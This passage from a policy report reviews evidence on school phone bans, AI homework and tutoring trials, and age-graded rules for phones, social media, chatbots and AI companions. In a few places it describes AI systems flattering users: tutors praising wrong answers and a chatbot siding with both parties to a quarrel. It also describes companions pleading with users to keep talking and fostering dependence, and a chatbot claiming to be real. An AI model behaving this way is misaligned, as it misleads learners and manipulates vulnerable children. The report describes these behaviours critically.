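| Allcott and colleagues | Close to zero | Suspensions up about 16% in the first year | −0.2 SD in the first year, +0.16 SD by the second year after adoption |
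| Burland and colleagues | About +0.01 SD a year | – | – |
| Sungu and colleagues | +0.086 SD | – | No significant change |

### Whether small gains add up

Burland and colleagues found a gain of 0.0087 SD, which would move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 50.3rd. Barshay (2026), in *Three studies in a row show teeny-tiny or zero academic gains*, recalls being taught in graduate school that even a gain more than ten times as large is quite small. Thomas Kane, one of the researchers, told her that pouches cost only about $25 each, whereas tutoring can cost thousands of dollars per pupil. His team also compares the gain with the slow decline in American scores before the pandemic, which was 0.01 to 0.02 SD a year. On that scale, pouches recover about half of each year's loss.

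That argument depends on the gain recurring every year. If it did, pupils would be about 0.026 SD ahead after three years, and their average lead over those years would be about 0.017 SD. Allcott and colleagues rule out an average improvement of more than about 0.008 SD over the first three years. The two teams used different tests, and Burland and colleagues measured growth from autumn to spring, which leaves out anything pupils forget over the summer. Still, the results are hard to reconcile if the gains build up. Thomas Dee, who worked on the study by Allcott and colleagues, said he hoped the other team was right but was not "comfortable making that extrapolation", according to ABC News' *Do school phone bans help students learn?* (2026).

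Burland and colleagues found that phone pouches did not help low-scoring pupils more than others, though they did seem to reduce the share of pupils whose reading fell back badly in a given year. They also found gains of 0.015 to 0.019 SD in some subjects after statewide bans, but scores in those states were already on a different trend, so the bans may not be the cause.

The Indian effect is about ten times as large as the one Burland and colleagues found. Sungu and colleagues measured grades, which probably respond more to attention in lectures than a general test of reading and maths does. Silicon Canals reports that students with lower previous grades gained 0.161 SD. Marginal Revolution's *A new RCT on banning smartphones in the classroom* (2025) quotes an odd result from the paper's abstract: in spot checks, students without phones appeared more distracted, possibly because they missed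 checking them. The trial is good evidence that removing phones can raise adults' grades, but its participants were undergraduates and postgraduates, so it can't show how much a thirteen-year-old would gain.

### Discipline, behaviour and well-being

Phone bans create a new offence for which pupils can be punished. In the first year of Florida's ban, in-school suspensions rose by about 20% overall and by about 30% among Black pupils. Suspended pupils miss the lessons the ban was meant to protect, which could defeat its purpose. Suspensions mostly returned to normal in the second year, although they remained somewhat higher in middle and high schools. *Cell Phone Policies in Schools* (Prinstein and Evans, 2026) recommends that states publish disciplinary figures by race, gender and disability every year, which would show whether a school is enforcing its ban fairly.

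Pouches clearly reduce phone use, though it is hard to say by how much. In the survey by Allcott and colleagues, teachers estimated that the share of pupils using phones in class for personal reasons fell from 61% to 13%. Phone signals on school grounds fell by only about 30%, but these include signals from adults' phones and from phones left on inside pouches. ABC News reports that some pupils cheat by locking away an old phone or a phone-shaped rock.

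Less phone use did not bring every benefit that supporters of bans hope for. Allcott and colleagues found no measurable improvement in online bullying, attendance or pupils' own reports of paying attention. In Florida, however, unexcused absences fell, which may explain nearly half of the gain in scores at middle and high schools there.

Well-being fell in the first year with pouches and later rose above its starting point. The later rise is less certain because it was measured only in schools that adopted pouches early, which may differ from schools that started later.

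In England, Goodyear and colleagues found that pupils at schools that restricted phones scored 0.48 points lower on a well-being scale from 14 to 70, with a plausible range from 2.05 lower to 1.06 higher. The researchers had set 3 points as the smallest difference that would matter, so these policies seem unlikely to bring a worthwhile benefit. But 16 of the 20 restrictive schools let pupils keep their phones in their bags, so the study provides little evidence about stricter bans.

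Pupils at the restrictive schools spent about 40 minutes less on their phones during school, but their use over the whole weekday was not clearly different. Even a 40-minute cut over the whole weekday might have had little effect on well-being. Across the sample, each extra hour of weekday phone use was associated with well-being 0.53 points lower. If phones caused all of that difference, 40 minutes less would raise well-being by only about 0.36 points. A ban could still help in other ways, for example by getting pupils to talk to each other at lunch.

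### Why the results differ, and whether age matters

Earlier studies also had mixed results. Allcott and colleagues cite studies that found better test scores after bans in England, Spain and Rio de Janeiro, but no academic effect in Sweden. In Norwegian middle schools, bans were followed by better grades for girls, less bullying and fewer visits to mental health services.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from what each ban replaced. A phone pouch changes a lot at a school where each teacher set their own rules, but less where phones already stayed in bags. About 93% of the English schools that Goodyear and colleagues could have recruited already had restrictive policies, so a national ban there would change less than readers of the headlines might expect.

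Age may matter too, but the studies disagree about how. Allcott and colleagues found a test-score gain of about 0.024 SD in high schools and a loss roughly half that size in middle schools. Phone activity fell more in the high schools. The paper also cites a survey in which 72% of American high school teachers called phones a major distraction, compared with 33% of middle school teachers, and suggests that younger pupils, who have less self-control, may find other ways to disrupt a lesson. But Figlio and Özek found gains in middle and high schools together, and Burland and colleagues found no significant difference between school stages. The test-score results are too inconsistent to justify, on their own, a stricter phone rule for one age group than for the other.

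School laptops could also weaken the effect of a phone ban, because a pupil whose phone is in a pouch may watch the same videos on her laptop. Prinstein and Evans point out that no published study has tested a phone ban together with systematic limits on entertainment on school devices. They advise districts to block social media, games and general-purpose AI on those devices.

### Better practice scores and worse exams

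The main risk of AI in schoolwork is that pupils can hand in better answers while learning less. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school, in maths sessions covering about 15% of the curriculum in each of three grades. One group practised with a chatbot similar to ordinary ChatGPT. Another used a tutor version of the same model, which drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of answers. A third had only the usual resources, such as textbooks. All the pupils then took an exam without AI.

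During practice, pupils with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and pupils with the tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the plain-chatbot group scored 17% lower than the group that had never had AI, while the tutor group did about as well as that group, according to PsyPost. If pupils without AI had scored 40 out of 100 both times, the results would look like this:

| Group | Practice, with any AI allowed | Exam, without AI |
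|---|---|---|
| No AI | 40 | 40 |
| Plain chatbot | 59 | 33 |
| Tutor with hints | 91 | About 40 |

The hints prevented the harm, but the tutor's large advantage in practice did not carry over to the exam. A school that judged either product by practice scores would have considered it very successful.

A much larger study, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), suggests that the losses can grow over time. It followed 26,811 Chinese pupils in grades 7 to 12 (roughly ages 12 to 18) for 30 months. After pupils started using AI, their homework scores rose by 18%, but their scores in monthly closed-book exams fell by 20% within six months. Scores fell by 18% in the high school entrance exam and by 24% in the college entrance exam, and the full loss appeared only after about two years.

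The losses were concentrated among the roughly 80% of AI users who finished their homework unusually fast and got high marks for it, which suggests that they had AI do it for them. Pupils who used AI but spent about as long on homework as non-users lost little.

Pupils in this study chose when to start using AI. Strömberg and colleagues used the different starting times to separate the effect of AI from general trends, but a pupil who is losing interest in school may start copying from a chatbot for that reason, and his exam results might have fallen anyway. The pupils also came from a single county and reported their own AI use, according to The Decoder. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain, though its direction agrees with the Turkish experiment. *Faster Completion, Less Learning (2026)*, an analysis of millions of interactions on a commercial maths platform, also found that AI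 reduced both study time and how much pupils learned.

### Trials with better results

Tutoring products have done better in several recent trials. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (Harrison, Khowaja and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of Medly, an AI science tutor, with English pupils in Years 9 and 10, aged about 13 to 15. The researchers randomly assigned pupils to use Medly or revise in their own way for half an hour a week. After four weeks, the Medly group averaged 13.95 out of 35 and the other group 11.39, a difference of 0.33 standard deviations.

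This is a large effect for about two hours' work, and probably an overestimate. Almost a third of the 929 pupils never took the final test, and more dropped out of the comparison group than the Medly group. The test had only five questions and was not standardised. Harrison and colleagues call the result preliminary.

In a British trial of 165 pupils aged 13 to 15, published in 2025, Google's LearnLM team and the education company Eedi had human tutors check an AI tutor's messages before pupils saw them. After help from the supervised AI, pupils solved 66% of the first problems on the next topic, compared with 61% after help from human tutors alone. With so few pupils, the difference could be partly due to chance, but the trial suggests that an AI tutor can be useful when an adult checks its messages.

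*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) combined 14 experiments and found an average gain of 0.19 SD. The experiments covered different ages and products, so a school can't use the average to predict the effect of a particular chatbot. How pupils use AI seems to matter more. In one experiment the paper cites, learners who asked for hints later scored 0.29 SD higher on problems without AI than learners who asked for answers. In another, secondary pupils learned more when they had to take notes as well as use the AI.

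Contractor and Reyes also ran their own trial with 211 American undergraduates, who had up to 35 minutes to study a new topic and write an essay. Those allowed to use ChatGPT scored 0.28 SD higher on a test taken without AI immediately afterwards and 0.21 SD higher a week later, though the later result could more easily be due to chance. Students could use any time they saved on writing to read more, and both groups studied for about the same length of time. In China, by contrast, pupils with AI finished their homework in 45 minutes instead of 64.

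This gives schools a practical advantage over parents. A teacher can keep a class working for the full lesson, ask pupils to explain an answer the AI helped with, and then test them without it. At home, a pupil can paste the question into the AI and do no more work. The trials therefore support supervised AI tutors in class more than unlimited AI help with homework.

### Rules in four places

American rules vary by state and sometimes by school stage. At least 40 states and the District of Columbia ban or restrict phones in schools, according to Barshay. Figlio and Özek (2026) report that Florida has banned phones during lessons since 2023 and extended the ban to the whole school day in elementary and middle schools in 2025. A sixteen-year-old there may still be able to use a phone at lunch, unless the district forbids it. Utah's ban, which covers the whole school day, started in the 2026–27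 school year. States have mostly left AI policy to districts, though Ohio required every public school district to adopt one by July 2026.

In England, government guidance from February 2024 advised schools to ban phones all day, including at break. It left the decision to schools, but in January 2026 ministers strengthened the advice and asked inspectors to check how schools applied it. A sixteen-year-old would therefore usually have less access to a phone at lunch in England than in Florida. Schools may let pupils use generative AI under supervision and within each product's age limit.

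Since August 2025, Finnish law has restricted phone use during lessons in comprehensive schools, which pupils attend from about age 7 to 16. Pupils may use phones with a teacher's permission, for example to learn or to manage a health condition, and schools set their own rules for breaks.

China has had stricter rules since 2021. Primary and secondary pupils may not normally bring phones to school, and those who need one must have their parents' consent and hand it in. National guidelines from 2025 set AI rules by school stage. Primary pupils may not use open-ended text generators on their own, middle school pupils may explore them to a limited extent, and high school pupils may use them more freely for research. No pupil may submit AI-generated work as their own.

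The guidelines account for the different needs that six-year-olds and seventeen-year-olds have when using AI. But Strömberg and colleagues found widespread signs of outsourced homework in a country that keeps most phones out of school. Students can still use chatbots to write their homework even if their school bans phones.

### Companion-like behaviour in school tools

A school's AI tutor can have some of a companion's features without anyone intending it. It may have a name and a cheerful personality, remember what a pupil said last week and praise every attempt. A little encouragement is part of good teaching. The danger signs are claims to have feelings, invitations to keep chatting after the work is done, and praise for wrong answers. The last is a particular problem in a tutor because a pupil who is told that a mistake is correct may learn it.

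Some school products are designed to resemble companions. Several American districts have offered pupils Sonny, a "wellbeing companion" they can text about their problems. AI drafts the replies, but staff supervise the conversations. This is safer than leaving a troubled child alone with a chatbot, although the child may still come to rely on Sonny.

In March 2024, the Los Angeles school district launched Ed, a school assistant chatbot that appeared as a smiling sun. The district took it offline a few months later, after the company behind it ran into financial trouble. Nobody has shown that pupils had become attached to Ed, but a school that encourages pupils to confide in a chatbot needs a plan for when it shuts down.

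School equipment can also give pupils access to ordinary AI companions. In an October 2025 report by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, 19% of high school pupils said that they or someone they knew had had a romantic relationship with AI. The share who had been in one themselves could be much lower, because dozens of classmates may know of the same relationship. Nearly a third of pupils who talked to AI for personal reasons had done so on a device or service from their school. They may have been using general-purpose chatbots, so the survey can't show that educational tools behave like companions.

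Blocking general-purpose AI, as Prinstein and Evans advise, would stop much of this on school devices. But older pupils may need to learn to use it well, which is a reason to license a restricted version for them. A licence alone doesn't make a product safe. In January 2026, England's Department for Education extended its safety standards for school AI to cover manipulation and pupils' emotional and social development. New York's exemptions are unlikely to cover a school tutor that can talk about anything.

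Schools could learn more from trials they are already running. The Medly trial measured test marks and how many questions pupils answered. In future trials, schools could also count conversations that stray from the subject and ask pupils whether, when upset, they would rather talk to the AI tutor than to a teacher or friend.

### Teaching pupils about AI companions

Under England's new guidance on relationships and health education, in force since September 2026, secondary schools are expected to teach that chatbots can create false intimacy and give harmful advice. Florida's 2023 law requires lessons for grades 6 to 12, roughly ages 11 to 18, on how social media can affect mental health and manipulate behaviour. Much of that also applies to AI companions, but the law's list of topics was written for social media.

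Nobody knows yet how well such lessons work. Prinstein and Evans report that no commercially available digital-literacy course has been tested for its effects on pupils' attitudes or behaviour. Telling pupils that a chatbot isn't human probably won't be enough, since many adults who are attached to chatbots already know that.

A lesson could instead show pupils a chatbot's sycophancy. The teacher invents a quarrel between two friends and shows the class how a chatbot responds to each friend's version. If it tells both friends they are right, pupils can discuss what each friend would do next and what a good friend would have said. Older pupils could then look at how an AI companion replies when a user tries to end the conversation, and work out how the company benefits if the user keeps talking.

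To test the lesson, a school could randomly choose which classes get it first. Three months later, it could show every class a new one-sided account of a quarrel and a flattering reply to it, then count how many pupils ask what the other person would say. The school could separately survey pupils about whether they had changed how they use chatbots at home, where it can't observe them.

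## Access rules by school stage: four approaches compared

Outside school hours, rules for pupils have to come from governments, companies or parents. The four main approaches are a firm minimum age, access that widens with age, design rules that apply at any age, and parental choice. Many organisations combine them.

### Who supports each approach

Jonathan Haidt is the best-known supporter of firm age limits. *The Four New Norms*, a leaflet from his Anxious Generation campaign, recommends that children have only a basic phone, with few apps and no web browser, until they start high school at about 14. They would stay off social media until 16, and pupils of all ages would keep phones and smartwatches in lockers or locked pouches for the whole school day. The fourth norm is more independence and free play, because Haidt thinks adults have overprotected children in the real world and underprotected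 them online. In *Why the World Is Drawing a Line on Social Media for Kids* (2026), Haidt describes lobbying leaders in Davos, London and Brussels to put the age of 16 into law.

The norms don't mention AI companions, but Haidt opposes them for children, who he says have to learn "how to deal with real people who are frustrating" (Fortune, 2025). Common Sense Media sets the firmest limit. For *AI Companions Decoded* (2025), it worked with Stanford experts to test Character.AI, Replika and similar apps, and concluded that nobody under 18 should use them. Its *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs* repeats the advice but applies it to companions "at least in their current form", so the advice could change if the products become safer.

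Governments mostly favour firm limits for social media. UNICEF's *Drawing a line in digital spaces* (2026) counted 36 jurisdictions that were discussing, proposing or enforcing an age limit in March 2026. Of the 29 that had named an age, 24 had chosen 15 or 16. Only four were considering letting parents override the limit.

The most detailed graded proposal comes from a European Commission panel of specialists led by Jörg Fegert, a child psychiatrist, and Maria Melchior, a health researcher. *Child safety online* (Fegert and Melchior, 2026) recommends supervised use up to 12, growing independence from 13 to 15 and mostly independent use from 16. Fegert and Melchior argue that exposure to online services grows quickly in adolescence, while parents' oversight declines and self-control develops more slowly. Under-13s could use social media and AI companions only with a parent's consent or for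 education. Countries could add stricter limits for teenagers, but would have to reconsider them once companies had made their services safe.

In September 2026 the European Commission proposed the EU KIDS Act, which would set rules for social media by age (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU proposes Kids Act banning social media for under-13s*). Under-13s would have no social media. At 13 and 14, children could have a "mini account" that a parent manages, with few contacts and at most an hour a day. They could open their own account at 15, but until 18 they would have no infinite scroll, night-time notifications or messages from strangers. The European Parliament and the member states still have to approve the law.

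The Act would apply the same AI rules to everyone under 18. Xinhua's *EU proposes social media ban for children under 13* (2026) reports that AI companions and chatbots would be off by default and could not simulate relationships in ways that might create emotional dependence. Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbots and Your Child* (2026) instead varies its advice on general-purpose chatbots by age. It recommends that children aged 6 to 12 use them only alongside a parent, and that teenagers use them under supervision for homework and creative work but never for friendship or emotional support. The American Psychological Association took a similar view of social media in 2023, when it advised adults to monitor most children of about 10 to 14 and allow more independence as they gain skills.

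UNICEF puts more weight on design. Its *Age restrictions alone won't keep children safe online* (2025) warns that bans may backfire and asks governments to make companies build safer products. UNICEF accepts age limits as part of a wider policy. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups, is more opposed to age limits. In Smalley's *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law* (2026), EDRi adviser Simeon de Brouwer says platforms should have to prove they are safe, rather than users having to prove they are old enough.

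Design rules are harder to enforce against dependence than against a feature like infinite scroll, which a regulator can check for in a minute. Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, asks where engagement ends and dependence begins.

Ambrose, writing for the industry-funded think tank ITIF, would leave most decisions to parents. Ambrose argues that good parental controls accommodate differences between families better than a single rule can, and that parents should be the first to deal with time limits, violent content and one-sided attachments to chatbots. The American Academy of Pediatrics also offers families a media plan that they can adapt to each child. UNICEF, by contrast, says parents "are being asked to do the impossible", because they would have to monitor platforms they didn't design and dozens of apps around the clock.

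### What pupils could use at each age

The firm limits are Haidt's, plus Common Sense Media's rule on companions. The graded rules for phones and schools come from Fegert and Melchior, those for social media from the KIDS Act, those for companions from both of these sources, and those for chatbots from Common Sense Media. The last two columns follow UNICEF and Ambrose. Unmarked entries come from a published proposal, and those marked † are inferences. For example, Haidt's norms give no age for a general-purpose chatbot, but a pupil would probably get one with a smartphone at 14.

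| Product | Age | Firm minimum age | Graded access | Design rules | Parents decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal smartphone | 11–13 | Basic phone only | Supervised use until 13 | Family decides† | Family decides† |
| | 14–15 | Yes, but locked away at school | Yes, with guidance† | Family decides† | Family decides† |
| | 16–17 | Yes, but locked away at school | Yes† | Family decides† | Family decides† |
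| Social media | 11–13 | No | None until 13, then a mini account | Safer version | Family decides† |
| | 14–15 | No | Mini account until 15, then own account | Safer version | Family decides† |
| | 16–17 | Yes | Own account, no addictive features | Safer version | Family decides† |
| General-purpose chatbot | 11–13 | No† | Beside a parent until 13, then supervised | Safer version† | Family decides |
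| | 14–15 | Yes† | Supervised, for schoolwork and creative work | Safer version† | Family decides |
| | 16–17 | Yes† | Mostly independent use† | Safer version† | Family decides |
| Companion app | 11–13 | No | Parent's consent until 13, then off by default | Yes, if it avoids fostering dependence† | Family decides |
| | 14–15 | No | Off by default, no relationships that foster dependence | Yes, if it avoids fostering dependence† | Family decides |
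| | 16–17 | No | Off by default, no relationships that foster dependence | Yes, if it avoids fostering dependence† | Family decides |
| Supervised school AI tool | 11–13 | Yes† | For set tasks | Yes† | School decides† |
| | 14–15 | Yes† | For set tasks | Yes† | School decides† |
| | 16–17 | Yes† | For set tasks | Yes† | School decides† |

The approaches differ most over social media at 14 and 15 and over AI companions at every age. None gives a reason to keep a supervised AI tool out of lessons, so a school could introduce one before the wider argument is settled.

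Some products don't fit neatly into one row of the table. Meta AI is a general assistant that Meta offered to users as young as 13. Common Sense Media allows teenagers to use chatbots for homework, but it advised against Meta AI for everyone under 18 after tests in which the chatbot claimed to be real and discussed self-harm (Common Sense Media, 2025).

### One pupil from 11 to 18

Ines is an invented pupil who starts secondary school at 11. Her mother works most evenings, and her new classmates make their plans in a group chat.

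With a firm minimum age, Ines has a basic phone. She can call and text her friends, but she misses the group chat unless other parents have made the same choice. With graded access, she uses a tablet in the kitchen and asks a chatbot about volcanoes on evenings when her mother is home to sit beside her. Design rules leave the choice of phone to her mother but make the apps on it less compelling. If parents decide everything, her mother might give her an old smartphone and may or may not remember to switch on its parental controls.

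When Ines is 14, her best friend moves abroad. Under Haidt's norms she now has a smartphone, but she can't follow her friend on Instagram for another two years. The KIDS Act would let her follow her friend for up to an hour a day through a mini account. She also wants an AI companion to talk to at night. Common Sense Media would say no, and the KIDS Act would turn the app off by default and stop it from posing as a devoted friend in ways likely to make her dependent. Under design rules alone, she could talk to a companion that doesn't plead with her to stay when she says goodbye. If her mother decides, the outcome depends a lot on whether Ines tells her.

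Under the firm limit, Ines opens her first social media account at 16. Under graded access, she has already had her own account for a year by then, after two years of practice with a mini account. In both cases, she has used the same supervised chemistry tutor at school throughout.

When a teenager turns eighteen, the firm limit on AI companions ends and they can download one for the first time. The KIDS Act's protections against addictive features and simulated relationships end the same day. After that, only design rules that also cover adults would still apply.

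### How the answer depends on the facts

Suppose that most children evade age checks, as most Australians under 16 have so far. Let $e$ be the share who evade a ban and $d$ the share of harm that a safer design prevents. If harm is spread evenly and the ban fully protects those who obey it, the ban prevents $1-e$ of the harm, while a design rule for all users prevents $d$. With $e = 0.6$ and $d = 0.5$, both made up, the ban prevents 40% and the design rule 50%. Together they prevent

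$$(1-e) + e\,d = 0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.7.$$

But a design rule that protects only users whom the company knows to be minors prevents just 20%, because a child who passes as an adult gets the adult version. Much of the KIDS Act has this weakness. Design rules that cover everyone therefore work better when evasion is widespread. Haidt's advice on phones would also work fairly well, since a parent who buys a basic phone doesn't need an age check.

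If companions turned out to help isolated teenagers, a ban until 18 would do much more harm. Design rules would look better, because they could keep the benefit and remove the manipulation. The case for parental choice would improve less than it might seem, since a teenager with nobody to talk to may not be able to ask a parent either. The benefit might also come from a different kind of product. Alison Darcy argues in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences publication that a therapeutic chatbot uses its bond with the user to help them do difficult psychological work, whereas in a companion app "the relationship is the product". Darcy has an interest in this distinction because she founded the mental health chatbot company Woebot. If only therapeutic chatbots helped, a government could exempt them and still keep companions from minors.

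The case for firm age limits would be strongest if harm depended on the age of first use. Fegert and Melchior cite research from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia in which getting a first smartphone at 12 was linked to mental health problems a year later, while getting one at 13 had no statistically significant link to depression. They suggest that thirteen-year-olds are more ready, but finding a significant effect at one age and not at another doesn't establish that the effects differ. In an invented example, a phone raises a depression score by 6 points at 12, give or take 4, and by 4 points at 13, give or take 5. Only the range at 12 excludes zero, but the difference between the two effects is 2 points, give or take about 6, so there may be no difference at all. The hospital announced the study under the headline that age limits alone won't fix the risks.

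Starting age could also be a reason against graded access. If early exposure does lasting damage, a mini account at 13 might start that damage two years earlier than a full account at 15. But if the harm comes mainly from starting without guidance, the mini account is the better choice. Researchers could test which is true by randomly offering some families a mini account at 13 and asking others to wait until 15, then comparing the children at 16.

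Parents also differ widely in time and skill. Fegert and Melchior report that children from disadvantaged families tend to have weaker digital skills and more bad experiences online, while better-off parents have more resources to guide their children. These differences are a bigger problem for leaving decisions to parents than for the other approaches, because the children who most need help would often get the least. The differences strengthen the case for firm limits and design rules, which require less of each family.

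### Objections to graded rules

Critics of age limits worry about what happens when protection ends. McNeil and Chan (2026), in *EU chief proposes bloc-wide social media ban for kids under 13*, quote de Brouwer's prediction that platforms will target children "as soon as they're a day older than the threshold". This objection is stronger against a single age limit, which can take a child from no access to full access overnight, than against graded rules, which give some practice first. But the KIDS Act still has abrupt steps. The one-hour cap ends at 15, and the ban on infinite scroll ends at 18, before self-control has fully matured. Extending the most important design rules to adults would remove the step at 18.

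More stages also mean more ages to check, and face checks can't reliably separate a fourteen-year-old from a fifteen-year-old. Limits based on birthdays would split classes. Sweden plans to base its limit on the calendar year in which a child turns 15. Swedish schools group most pupils by year of birth, so nearly the whole class would get access together.

Enforcement could be unequal too. A mini account requires a parent who can set it up and is willing to manage it, so a thirteen-year-old whose father doesn't understand the form may get no account, or may borrow his. UNICEF warns that systems for checking parental consent can be unreliable and unfair, especially in poorer countries. De Brouwer adds that people need a smartphone to use the EU's age-check app, and that some marginalised people have no identity documents. The Commission replies that the app doesn't store documents or biometric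 data, which addresses a privacy concern but doesn't help people without documents. Schools or local offices could confirm a pupil's age and help parents set up accounts, though this would need money and staff.

The hardest objection concerns pupils who rely on online contact because they have little elsewhere. UNICEF calls social media "a lifeline" for many isolated and marginalised children. Fegert and Melchior report that LGBT adolescents may be more likely to look online for health information and for people like them, but also face more harassment, grooming and disclosure of their sexuality without consent. They add that in-person support may work better. This is a fair reply where such support exists, but it doesn't help a gay fourteen-year-old in a village with no youth group. His mini account could also reveal his sexuality to his parents. Regulators could reduce that risk by letting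 parents control time and contacts without seeing messages or searches, although even a list of contacts can reveal a lot.

De Brouwer also argues that Greta Thunberg could not have launched her climate campaign without online services. Thunberg was 15 when she began her school strike in 2018, so the KIDS Act would have allowed her to have her own account, but Haidt's age limit of 16 would not. The example is therefore an argument against Haidt's limit.

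Disabled pupils may need exceptions at any age. A pupil who monitors diabetes through a phone can't lock it away all day, and one who is too ill to leave home may use up a one-hour limit on social contact before lunch. Schools already make exceptions for medical devices, and a government could let doctors or schools approve extra time. But pupils would have to disclose a condition to get it, and families who are good at dealing with officials would probably get it more often. Leaving assistive tools and private messages with approved contacts outside the time limit would help more of these pupils without making them apply.
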